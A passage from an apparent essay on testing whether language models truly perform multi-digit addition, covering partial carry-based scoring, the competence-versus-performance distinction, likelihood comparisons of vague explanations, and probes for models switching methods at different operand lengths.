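A similar partial score would be easy to add to tests of ordinary addition. The two digits in a column leave only two possible values for the correct answer digit, depending on whether a carry arrives. For 247 + 356, the units digit must be 3, the tens digit 9 or 0, and the hundreds digit 5 or 6. A researcher could count a digit as "right apart from the carry" if it matches one of these values. The answer 503 would then pass, while the misaligned sum 2,470 + 356 = 2,826 would fail.

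If this partial score stayed high on long operands while exact-match accuracy collapsed, the model would still be matching and adding the right digits but failing to carry correctly. If both scores collapsed at the same length, misaligned digits would be a more likely cause. The partial score would show which part of the task failed, but it would not identify the algorithm.

### Competence and performance

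The idea that a model can add but fails for some other reason relies on a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains *competence* as the internal knowledge behind an ability and *performance* as what a system does when it uses that ability. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the example of someone who can't read a page because their view is blocked, but who still has the ability to read.

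Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines that fail in ways people don't. Such failures might reflect a deep difference in ability or be superficial. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank, who showed that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model can do. In tests of addition, these demands might include reading unfamiliar symbols or keeping track of 100 digit positions.

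The objection to this defence is that it can excuse any error. If someone blames every wrong answer on tokenization, noise or an awkward prompt, no result could count against the claim that the model can add, and the claim explains nothing. The claim that the model uses an ensemble of heuristics has the same problem if the ensemble may contain any rule.

The test with 20 sums gives a rough idea of what this freedom costs. Consider the claim that the model can add but that some unknown factor affects its performance on each kind of sum. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible for each kind, the average likelihood of the earlier result is

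$$\frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{110} \approx 0.0008.$$

The result was about 16 times as likely under the one-column lookahead as under the vague claim, because the vague claim spreads its probability over every possible outcome while the lookahead predicts a specific one. If the model had got about half of each group right, that result would have been much more likely under the vague claim.

A claim about competence is testable when it specifies the interfering factor and predicts what happens without it. For example, if a model can add long numbers but loses track of the columns, its wrong answers should often be correct sums of shifted operands, and its accuracy should improve when the prompt labels the columns. If neither happens, that is evidence against this explanation, though some other factor could still be hiding the model's ability to add.

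Raju and Netrapalli assume that a language model behaves like a perfect model with slightly altered parameters. They argue that researchers could in principle test this by running the language model on every possible input and checking whether a slightly altered perfect model gives the same answers. In practice, there are far too many long sums to test, and Raju and Netrapalli don't specify how large an alteration still counts as slight.

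Their formula for accuracy is easier to test, but it doesn't identify the competence behind the errors. They acknowledge that more than one perfect model could exist for the same task and leave that question for later work. The fit also doesn't show how the noise builds up, since their two versions of the formula fit about equally well. A good fit therefore supports the idea that noise accumulates more than it supports any particular procedure for adding.

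### Different mechanisms for different inputs

A model might use one mechanism for familiar sums and another for unfamiliar ones. Raju and Netrapalli suspect this of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors are irregular. In that case, a model's failures on 50-digit sums would show how it adds 50-digit numbers but might show nothing about how it adds three-digit ones.

The accuracy curve can't rule out that a model switches between methods, because a model that mixes a perfect method with a useless one in different proportions at each length can produce any curve. Switching is therefore another explanation that can fit any result unless it comes with a prediction about when the switch occurs.

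A network might also combine several mechanisms rather than switch cleanly between two methods. Each mechanism would contribute to the scores for each digit, as the imperfect copies do in the Pizza networks. On short sums, strong memories of common answers might outweigh a weak column procedure. On long sums, the memories would contribute little, so the column procedure's faults would show. The unfamiliar sums would then reveal a mechanism that was present all along. But a network could instead use a reliable procedure on short sums and rough guesses on long ones.

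One way to look for a switch is to place the same small problem inside operands of different lengths. For example, the pairs 247 + 356 and 241 + 362 can form the middle of two longer sums:

$$312{,}247{,}130 + 421{,}356{,}215 = 733{,}603{,}345$$

$$312{,}241{,}130 + 421{,}362{,}215 = 733{,}603{,}345$$

None of the added columns produces a carry or has a raw sum close to 10, so the difficult part of the problem stays the same. A one-column lookahead should give 733,503,345 for the first sum and the correct answer for the second, just as it should for the short versions. If a model shows this contrast at three, nine and 20 digits, it probably handles carries similarly at all three lengths, even if its overall accuracy falls.

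If the contrast appears only above a certain length, the model may switch methods at that length. A change in the number of tokens or in how they divide the digits could have the same effect, so the researcher should repeat the test with the small problem at different positions. This is easier with models that use single-digit tokens, because adding digits doesn't change how the tokenizer splits the existing ones.
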